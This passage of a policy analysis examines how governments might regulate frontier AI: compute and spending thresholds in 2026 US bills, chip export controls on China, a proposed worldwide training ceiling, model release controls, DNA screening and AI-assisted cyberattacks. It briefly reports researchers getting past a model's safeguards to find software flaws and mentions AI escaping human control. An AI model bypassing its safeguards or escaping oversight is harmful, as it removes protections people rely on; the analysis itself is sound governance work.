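A threshold could move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. But if the largest run is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 1.3 × 10^26, which is too high to cover most of the 2026 Claude models. The threshold also rises with each new largest run, so a dangerous model can lose coverage without becoming any safer.

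Regulators could instead use effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, but it is hard to measure. After a year of progress, a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 1.5 × 10^26 at the lowest published rate of improvement and 3 × 10^27 at the highest. A developer and a regulator could each use a credible estimate and disagree about whether the law applied.

Capability tests measure what regulators care about, and they can include the effects of reasoning, distillation and scaffolding. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do and also covers systems that combine several models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The federal government would get access to models for testing but could not block a release or force the developer to fix problems the tests found.

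Tests happen only after a model exists, though, and by then its developer may be using it internally or a thief may have stolen it. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and better scaffolding may later draw out abilities they missed. Someone also still has to choose which of the thousands of available models to test, which is the problem a compute threshold was meant to solve.

Rules can also impose duties on developers based on their size or spending. A developer can't escape these duties by training more efficiently, and a company spending billions of dollars on AI is easy to identify. The duties can cover its experiments, internal models and security as well as the models it releases.

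Whether a rule tests revenue or spending affects which developers it covers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, uses the example of SSI, a research company worth $32 billion with almost nothing on its website. Such a company could spend heavily on frontier research for years without selling anything, and a revenue test would miss it. The federal draft that FPF examined would have excluded every developer with $50 million or less in revenue, while the state laws use revenue only to decide which frontier developers count as large.

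### The American proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the 2026 proposals. Its July text combines a compute threshold with tests of company size, which is measured over the previous three years and includes affiliated companies.

| Tier | Trigger | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports, incident reports |
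| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework, registration, annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

*Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier. This design answers the complaint that compute thresholds burden start-ups, because the expensive duties apply only to companies that can pay for them. SSI would stay out of the middle tier as long as it had no revenue, however much it spent.

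But the size tests apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every training run below 10^26 FLOP would not be in any tier. The bill's strongest power has the same gap. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. As written, this power would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

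The regulator could not fix this by lowering the threshold, because the bill allows only increases. The bill tells the regulator to consider algorithmic efficiency, but rising efficiency is mainly a reason to lower the threshold. Reviews would take place at least every two years, and if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run could grow 25-fold between reviews.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original bill as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external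 use.

Both rivals therefore depend heavily on capability assessments, but each still needs a rule for deciding which models or developers to assess. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes a FLOP figure.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government evaluator CAISI could also require companies to set and respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. In November, Dario Amodei made a related proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. A jump in capability would trigger the wait, regardless of how much compute produced it.

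Rules triggered by capability need an agreed way to measure it, and the choice of measure could decide whether the rules apply. For example, a limit based on pretraining loss would not have captured the jump in ability from GPT-4o to o1.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has also supported an ordinary compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft bill by Anthropic treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks criticised a 10^25 cutoff again after Amodei's November appeal for legislation, saying that leading models use about 100 times as much compute.

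Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is far below the largest training runs and that more start-ups will reach it. But a cutoff near 10^27 would miss almost all of Anthropic's recent models. Combining the 10^25 threshold with a spending test would protect start-ups without exempting leading developers.

A law's compute threshold is also a poor guide to how strict the law is. Anthropic's draft bill had a threshold ten times lower than the original FRONTIER Act's, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker.

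### What each trigger catches under each cost assumption

| Trigger | Costly to lead and to follow | Costly to lead, cheap to follow | Cheap to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Catches leaders and serious followers, but needs raising as budgets grow | Catches most leaders if set low, misses many followers | Misses most frontier models |
| Threshold that moves with the largest run | Catches the leaders with a steady workload | Catches the biggest spenders, misses followers | Follows the largest run, which may not be the best model |
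| Capability test | Works, but only after training | Works for any model the regulator knows about | Still identifies dangerous models, but many are hard to find |
| Developer's spending | Catches nearly all serious developers | Catches leaders, misses small followers | Catches rich developers only |

The middle column fits the evidence so far best. In that case, a rule triggered by a developer's spending suits the leading developers. There are only a handful of them, and it makes little sense to exempt one because its latest model was efficient to train.

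Followers need a trigger other than training compute. Open-weight models are the easiest to test because a regulator can download them without the developer's permission. But if a test found a serious danger, the model would already be available for anyone to download.

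## Can control of chips decide who leads or stop dangerous training?

Laws with compute thresholds apply to developers that already have the chips they need. Governments can also control who gets chips and what the owners do with them, for two reasons. One is to slow down a rival country, which works as long as more compute produces better models, even if the rival can still build good ones. The other is to stop anyone in the world from training a dangerous model, which works only while a small cluster of chips is not enough to train one, because a single success anywhere would defeat the purpose.

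Better algorithms therefore threaten efforts to stop dangerous training much more than efforts to control who leads. American export controls probably set China back by months rather than years, but they can keep doing so as algorithms improve. A worldwide limit on training compute could in principle prevent dangerous models, but at the fastest estimated rate of algorithmic progress it might work for only about two years unless governments also restricted research.

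### American chip controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy that pairs these controls with building more computing capacity at home and with partners. The goal is to widen the compute gap with China and be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.

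US policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government banned exports to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. By January 2026 it was preparing to allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely, and total H200 shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive.

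The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the H200 a chip just below the American frontier and interprets the change as a move from exclusion to managed access. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales at the full cap would raise China's total processing power to at least 3.5 times its projected 2026 level. The actual increase could be smaller, because officials may license far fewer chips and Beijing wants its companies to rely less on American ones.

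Later changes tightened the rules. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences. In November, the bureau turned to remote access, because Chinese developers that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 35 per cent of peak speed, that many could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, roughly half of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Data centres already above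 the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted to China.

The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licensing tiers for the whole world and controlled some model weights. American policy therefore focuses on hardware, although a finished model is much easier to move across a border than chips are.

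### What the controls have achieved

China makes very little AI compute of its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Using assumptions that favour Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that even if the company made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. The Asia Society reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC pays 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for a comparable process, and that the share of its chips that work is about a third of TSMC's.

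Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months, according to Epoch AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China has enough compute for a few high-priority training runs, so its best models can be competitive. Its compute shortage instead limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once, and how many customers they can serve.

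Chinese developers describe the same problem. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of his team's compute, while OpenAI and others were devoting theirs to next-generation research. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, notes that leaders at Tencent and DeepSeek have also named access to chips as their main constraint. If new methods come from experiments, a shortage that mostly limits research could set Chinese developers back more over several years than current benchmarks show.

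Critics think the controls have backfired. The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese companies, having no alternative, found workarounds and better designs, so their progress depends less and less on how much hardware they have. DeepSeek's memory-saving attention mechanism is one such design. But export controls are not the only reason Chinese labs focus on efficiency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that they do so partly because they lack capital and partly because Beijing has other priorities, such as getting businesses to adopt AI and building it into machines.

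The efficiency that Chinese labs gained from chip shortages also helps China's position less than the critics suggest, because those labs have published many of their best methods and American labs can use them on far more chips. But publication also helps every other lab in the world that is trying to catch up, which makes dangerous training harder to prevent.

Enforcement has been a clearer weakness. The American Action Forum cites smuggling and inconsistent rules across allied countries as problems, and describes several bills meant to address them, including the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act. On 23 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to seven entities in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

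### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two paths to examine how much difference better enforcement would make. On the transactional path, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. On the strict path, the administration and Congress enforce limits on remote access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

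Rhodium measures the gap by dividing the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms. The last two columns of the table below convert its figures into time, using the earlier formula for a follower's lag. In that formula, *G* is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute.

| Path and year | Compute gap | Lag if G = 15 | Lag if G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
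| Transactional, 2027 | 7-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| Strict, 2027 | 12-fold | 11 months | 8 months |
| Transactional, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 5-fold | 7 months | 5 months |
| Transactional, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 3-fold | 5 months | 3 months |
| Strict, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 17-fold | 13 months | 9 months |
| Strict, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 5-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

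In 2027, strict enforcement adds about two months to the lead over China. By 2030 it could add four to six, but only if China fails to expand its own chip production. Opponents of strict controls, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that pressure speeds up that expansion. If they are right, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict controls with strong Chinese production and the transactional path with weak Chinese production. Rhodium's gap is fivefold in both cases, so strict controls would have given a larger lead in the years before 2030 but not in 2030 itself.

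These lags are rough estimates. They treat each country's compute as if one developer held all of it, and they leave out distillation, which shortens the lag. The lag would be longer if the leaders' effective compute grew more slowly. At only 4.5-fold growth a year, a 12-fold gap would mean a lag of 20 months.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, and Rhodium describes a dispute about its effects. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think such a lead could become decisive once models can build their successors without human help. They add that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. Huang and others expect the effects to arrive gradually, which would make a few months matter much less. Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely muddle along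 between the two paths, unwilling to commit to either, while Beijing keeps working towards self-reliance.

Chip controls stop slowing a rival if its methods are more efficient than the leader's by the same factor that its compute is smaller, and if it can keep those methods secret. On Rhodium's figures for 2027, the rival's methods would have to be 7 to 12 times as efficient. Efficiency gains that everyone shares don't cancel the effect of the controls, however large the gains are, unless models become so good that extra compute no longer improves them. Faster shared progress does shorten the delay, as the last column shows.

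### A worldwide ceiling on training

Preventing dangerous training takes a much more demanding system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose one led by the United States and China. They think AI far more capable than humans at every mental task could cause human extinction, so they want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades.

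The agreement has four main parts:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Governments find the chips that already exist and track new ones from the factory.
- Governments restrict research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify.

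The limit is very low by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the limit allows, and a run at the limit would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million at the rental prices used earlier. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. They also expected that by the time an agreement began, better methods would have made every permitted run more powerful.

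The limit on cluster size makes the ceiling enforceable. At 35 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need 5.7 years to complete 10^24 FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would require about 335. Spreading training over many sites could weaken this kind of monitoring.

Governments would have to find nearly all the existing chips, because the danger depends on the number they miss. If inspectors found 99 per cent of the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, the remaining 6,600 could still complete about 20 forbidden training runs at once.

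Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a much higher limit, starting at 10^27 FLOP. It also caps how fast a model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed, so it covers inference as well as training. The largest training runs of 2026 probably exceeded 10^27 FLOP slightly, but most of that year's Claude models took less than a tenth of that. A limit at that level would constrain the biggest spenders but leave much frontier development legal.

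A country can't achieve much of this alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years.

### Why a limit on chips leads to limits on research

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to get the same assurance. A 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after the next. Scher and colleagues use this rate, but Scher separately guessed 20-fold, based on recent models, which would take the limit below one chip within a year. Soon afterwards, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

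Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. The table shows, for each of three settings, how much methods would have to improve before someone could train the model there, and how long that improvement would take.

| Setting | Compute | Efficiency gain needed | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved run at the ceiling | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
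| 16 unmonitored H100s for a year | 1.75 × 10^23 FLOP | about 5,700-fold | 7.9 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |
| One H100 for a year | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | about 90,000-fold | 10.4 years | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |

In the first row, governments can still respond by refusing approval or lowering the ceiling. In the second row, the system fails because nobody is watching. The agreement can't prevent dangerous training once a dangerous model takes less than about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If such a model would take only 10^26 FLOP today, methods have to improve just 570-fold, and every wait in the table is between seven months and two years shorter.

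Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar invention during the agreement could use up much of the safety margin with little warning. An approach unlike today's deep learning might need so little compute that a ceiling on training compute would not restrict it.

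Monitoring chips wouldn't stop this research. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue would have been possible with eight H100s, half the size of the permitted cluster. Governments would have to watch researchers instead. Scher and colleagues expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Developers could continue to work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

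### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to impose such a ceiling and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring |
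| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and heavier inference | Distributed training; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing verification; weak enforcement |

All five pathways in the first column involve information. Governments can change a policy, and with great effort they might recover hidden chips, but they can't make people forget a method or prove that every copy of a model is gone. One pathway can also lead to another. Barnett judges that eight of the others could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's definition includes a model that could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor.

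Once that model exists, governments have to control inference, which is far harder than controlling training. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of that size has 1.28 terabytes of memory, and the best open models take up around a terabyte, so it could probably run one. Inspectors would have to cover much smaller clusters or verify that every chip ran only approved models.

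The problem would remain even if the model were kept secret. Developers create many copies of a model during training, on different chips and at different stages. A developer might delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. If the model can automate AI research, whoever has a copy can also use inference to find better algorithms. Interviews with human researchers would then reveal much less.

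### Objections to a ceiling

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think a substantial risk of extinction justifies these sacrifices, and that continued use of existing models would reduce them. Barnett warns that restraint will become more expensive as businesses depend on AI and investors bet on further progress. Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments indicate how large those bets already are.

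The monitoring would be intrusive, especially for researchers. Supporters point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict publication of nuclear research. That is a reasonable precedent for inspecting data centres, but a less convincing one for machine learning research, which has many more harmless uses and takes place in ordinary companies and universities. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a private race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

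States might refuse inspections, particularly of military data centres. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can identify what a chip is computing. Ansari finds that international proposals depend on tools that aren't yet good enough, including chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Until those tools are ready, inspectors would need physical access to the chips. If governments didn't trust even physical inspections, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off, which would also end the permitted use of existing models.

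Nobody knows where the points of no return are. Governments can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty could also justify restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary, and could make them hard to lift.

This objection is stronger against imposing a ceiling than against preparing for one. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent from the cloud, and keep chip production in few places. These steps cost relatively little and would be useful even if nobody ever imposed a ceiling. The full agreement requires leaders who already believe the danger is extreme, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. If only a frightening model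 can create that will, governments may not act until dangerous training has already happened.

Slowing a rival can also make a worldwide ceiling harder to reach. Export controls on chipmaking equipment help keep production concentrated, which makes new chips easier to track. But restrictions on chips give China a reason to build a separate supply chain, and a ceiling would need China's cooperation to monitor that supply chain. Rhodium's transactional path, by contrast, would give Chinese developers more compute and shrink America's lead, but more of their training would take place in data centres that American companies run and American officials could inspect.

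## What can be regulated if leading becomes cheap?

A ceiling on training compute stops working once a few unmonitored chips are enough to train a dangerous model. If modest hardware were enough to build a model as good as anyone's, governments could still try to control who releases models, how organisations use them, who pays for the damage and who can buy dangerous materials, and they could make attacks harder. None of these measures would reliably stop a determined group from training a model in secret, so their main purpose would be to limit what such a group could do with it.

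In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates two aims that governments often confuse. A *frontier target* is to track or influence the best models of the day, while a *fixed-capability target* is to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, away from people who would misuse it. Chip controls already serve the second aim only briefly, and they would serve neither if leading became cheap.

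### Limits on releasing or exporting models

A government can forbid a developer to publish a model's weights, or allow only approved customers to use the model. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that such restrictions will become more necessary as AI becomes more capable. The United States tried a severe version of these restrictions in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both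 models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at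 the government's request.

The episode showed that a government can get a leading model switched off almost at once if a company within its reach runs it. The legal basis was less clear. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated access to a model as an export, and that its published advice since 2009 had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer sued. An analysis in Lawfare expresses doubt that an arbitrary process with unknown standards will make AI reliably safer, and notes that rules on release do not cover models that companies use only internally.

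Such an order would achieve much less if leading were cheap. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order took away from ordinary customers something that attackers could get elsewhere.

More developers would make the problem worse, because the least cautious one decides when a capability spreads. If three developers each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent, and with 50 developers it rises to 99.5 per cent. Export limits may increase the number of developers. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

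### Users, damages and dangerous materials

Banks, hospitals and power companies are easy to find whichever model they use. A regulator can require them to test an AI system before relying on it, keep records, and have a person check important decisions. The EU AI Act places duties of this kind on organisations that use AI in high-risk settings such as hiring. Enforcing these duties requires regulators who understand each industry, and many countries already have them. But the duties mainly prevent accidents and carelessness, since a criminal running a downloaded model will ignore them.

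Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which gives developers and users a reason to be careful even where regulators have written no specific rule. But the injured person has to identify someone to sue, show that the AI system caused the harm, and collect the money. Collecting is a serious problem when small groups can build frontier models. Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $10,000. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to cover such large losses and the developer obeyed the requirement to buy it.

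Some attacks also need a physical ingredient that a model can't supply. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order synthetic DNA. The companies that make it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Toner's example is the screening rules in the Biden administration's since-revoked executive order on AI.

Screening works only if nearly all suppliers take part, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't. Customers can also split an order between companies, buy a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory, or design a sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list. Screening still has a large advantage over controlling models because the supplier has to deliver something physical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the same point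 about nuclear weapons, where controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Hacking requires only a computer and a target with a weakness, so governments have to make targets more secure.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Defences take time to build, and Toner's name for the time available is the *adaptation buffer*. It is close to Heim and Pilz's critical period, which runs from a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability until many others have it, but a clear forecast can start the buffer sooner:

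buffer = warning before the capability appears + lag before it spreads

Without warning before a closed model's release, the only buffer is the lag between closed and open models, recently four to seven months. Six months of warning would roughly double that buffer. If the developer notices the capability only after release, the warning time is negative and the buffer is shorter than the lag.

If leading became cheap, many groups could build the dangerous model as soon as they learned the method, so the lag could shrink to almost nothing. Governments would then have only the warning, and the lag would be shortest when they depended on it most.

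Toner suggests lengthening the buffer from both ends. Companies can hold back open versions of new capabilities for a while, and researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous capabilities are coming. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had just reported that its models were on the cusp of doing so.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the work for that time into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training infrastructure operators, building the newest models into widely used security software before attackers have anything as good, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, Toner suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and antivirals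 that work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

The plan could fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of coping with machines more capable than themselves. If a small group could build an AI system that escaped human control, DNA screening and security software might not help much, and governments would return to restricting research.

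### The cyberattacks of late 2026

Hacking is the first field in which widely available models have seriously tested the plan. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes how attackers take software that security teams wrote to test their own networks and connect it to a cheap open model or to illegally resold access to a closed one. This agent searches a network quickly and exhaustively, learns from its failures and costs little to run. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to break into European Commission systems.

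According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy and so easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. Defenders therefore already know how to stop most attacks by people with cheap models, but the attacks rose anyway. Organisations had neglected the basic measures for years, and it can now take attackers only minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed.

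AI can help defenders too. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues for models that learn what normal activity looks like and react to deviations. The NCSC's David Chismon thinks such systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

The best record of what defenders can do with a head start comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. If Chinese models reach that level in March 2027, as scaling01's extrapolation suggests, the head start will have lasted 11 months. These are the results for open-source software after almost seven months, from Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026) and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*.

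| Open-source flaws by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 12 per cent of the reported flaws had been patched. At the average pace since April, patching the rest would take another four years, although many of the reports were recent and the pace may increase. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 patched flaws, which includes only those that Anthropic's public register marks as fixed. The count behind the 12 per cent also includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report, so it is the better measure of progress.

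Checking software flaws is now slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check what AI models find. Some projects have agreed to take unchecked reports, which moves the checking to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 19 were not security flaws and that Stenberg had confirmed six as minor. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding and sends evidence with it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported, which suggests that careful checking saves time later, though Cornelißen is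 describing his own project.

A patch also protects only those who install it. Flaws that attackers are known to be using take a median of 87 days to patch, according to a Moody's report described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). With a four-month buffer, an organisation that took the median time would have about a month left for everything else, including finding the flaw and writing the patch.

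The backlog has done little visible harm so far. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Attackers evidently had enough old flaws to choose from. Glasswing's partners may also have fixed many flaws in their own products without announcing them.

The next models to spread may be much harder to defend against. On 1 December the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. The test network had no active defenders, so a real network might do better. But the November finding that good practice stops nearly all attacks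 applies to the models attackers had in the autumn, and it may not hold once they have models like the two that solved the test.

### What if defence isn't enough?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would follow if some technology made mass destruction cheap and no defence worked. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. He gives the example of physicists discovering how to make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials, in which case someone among the world's billions of people would use one.

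Bostrom argues that today's world could not survive such a discovery. States can't reliably stop people who act in secret, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and a few people want destruction for its own sake. Stopping dangerous individuals would require extremely effective *preventive policing*, which in practice means watching nearly everyone all the time. Other black balls would give states a reason to attack first, or would lead to slow collective damage. Preventing these harms would require strong global governance. Bostrom also considers halting dangerous research or changing people's motives, but doubts either would be reliable enough.

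Some arithmetic shows why the policing would have to be so thorough. Suppose *N* people could carry out an attack, each attempts it in a given year with probability *p*, and policing and defences let through fractions *s* and *d* of the attempts. The chance of at least one successful attack that year is about

1 − e^(−N × p × s × d)

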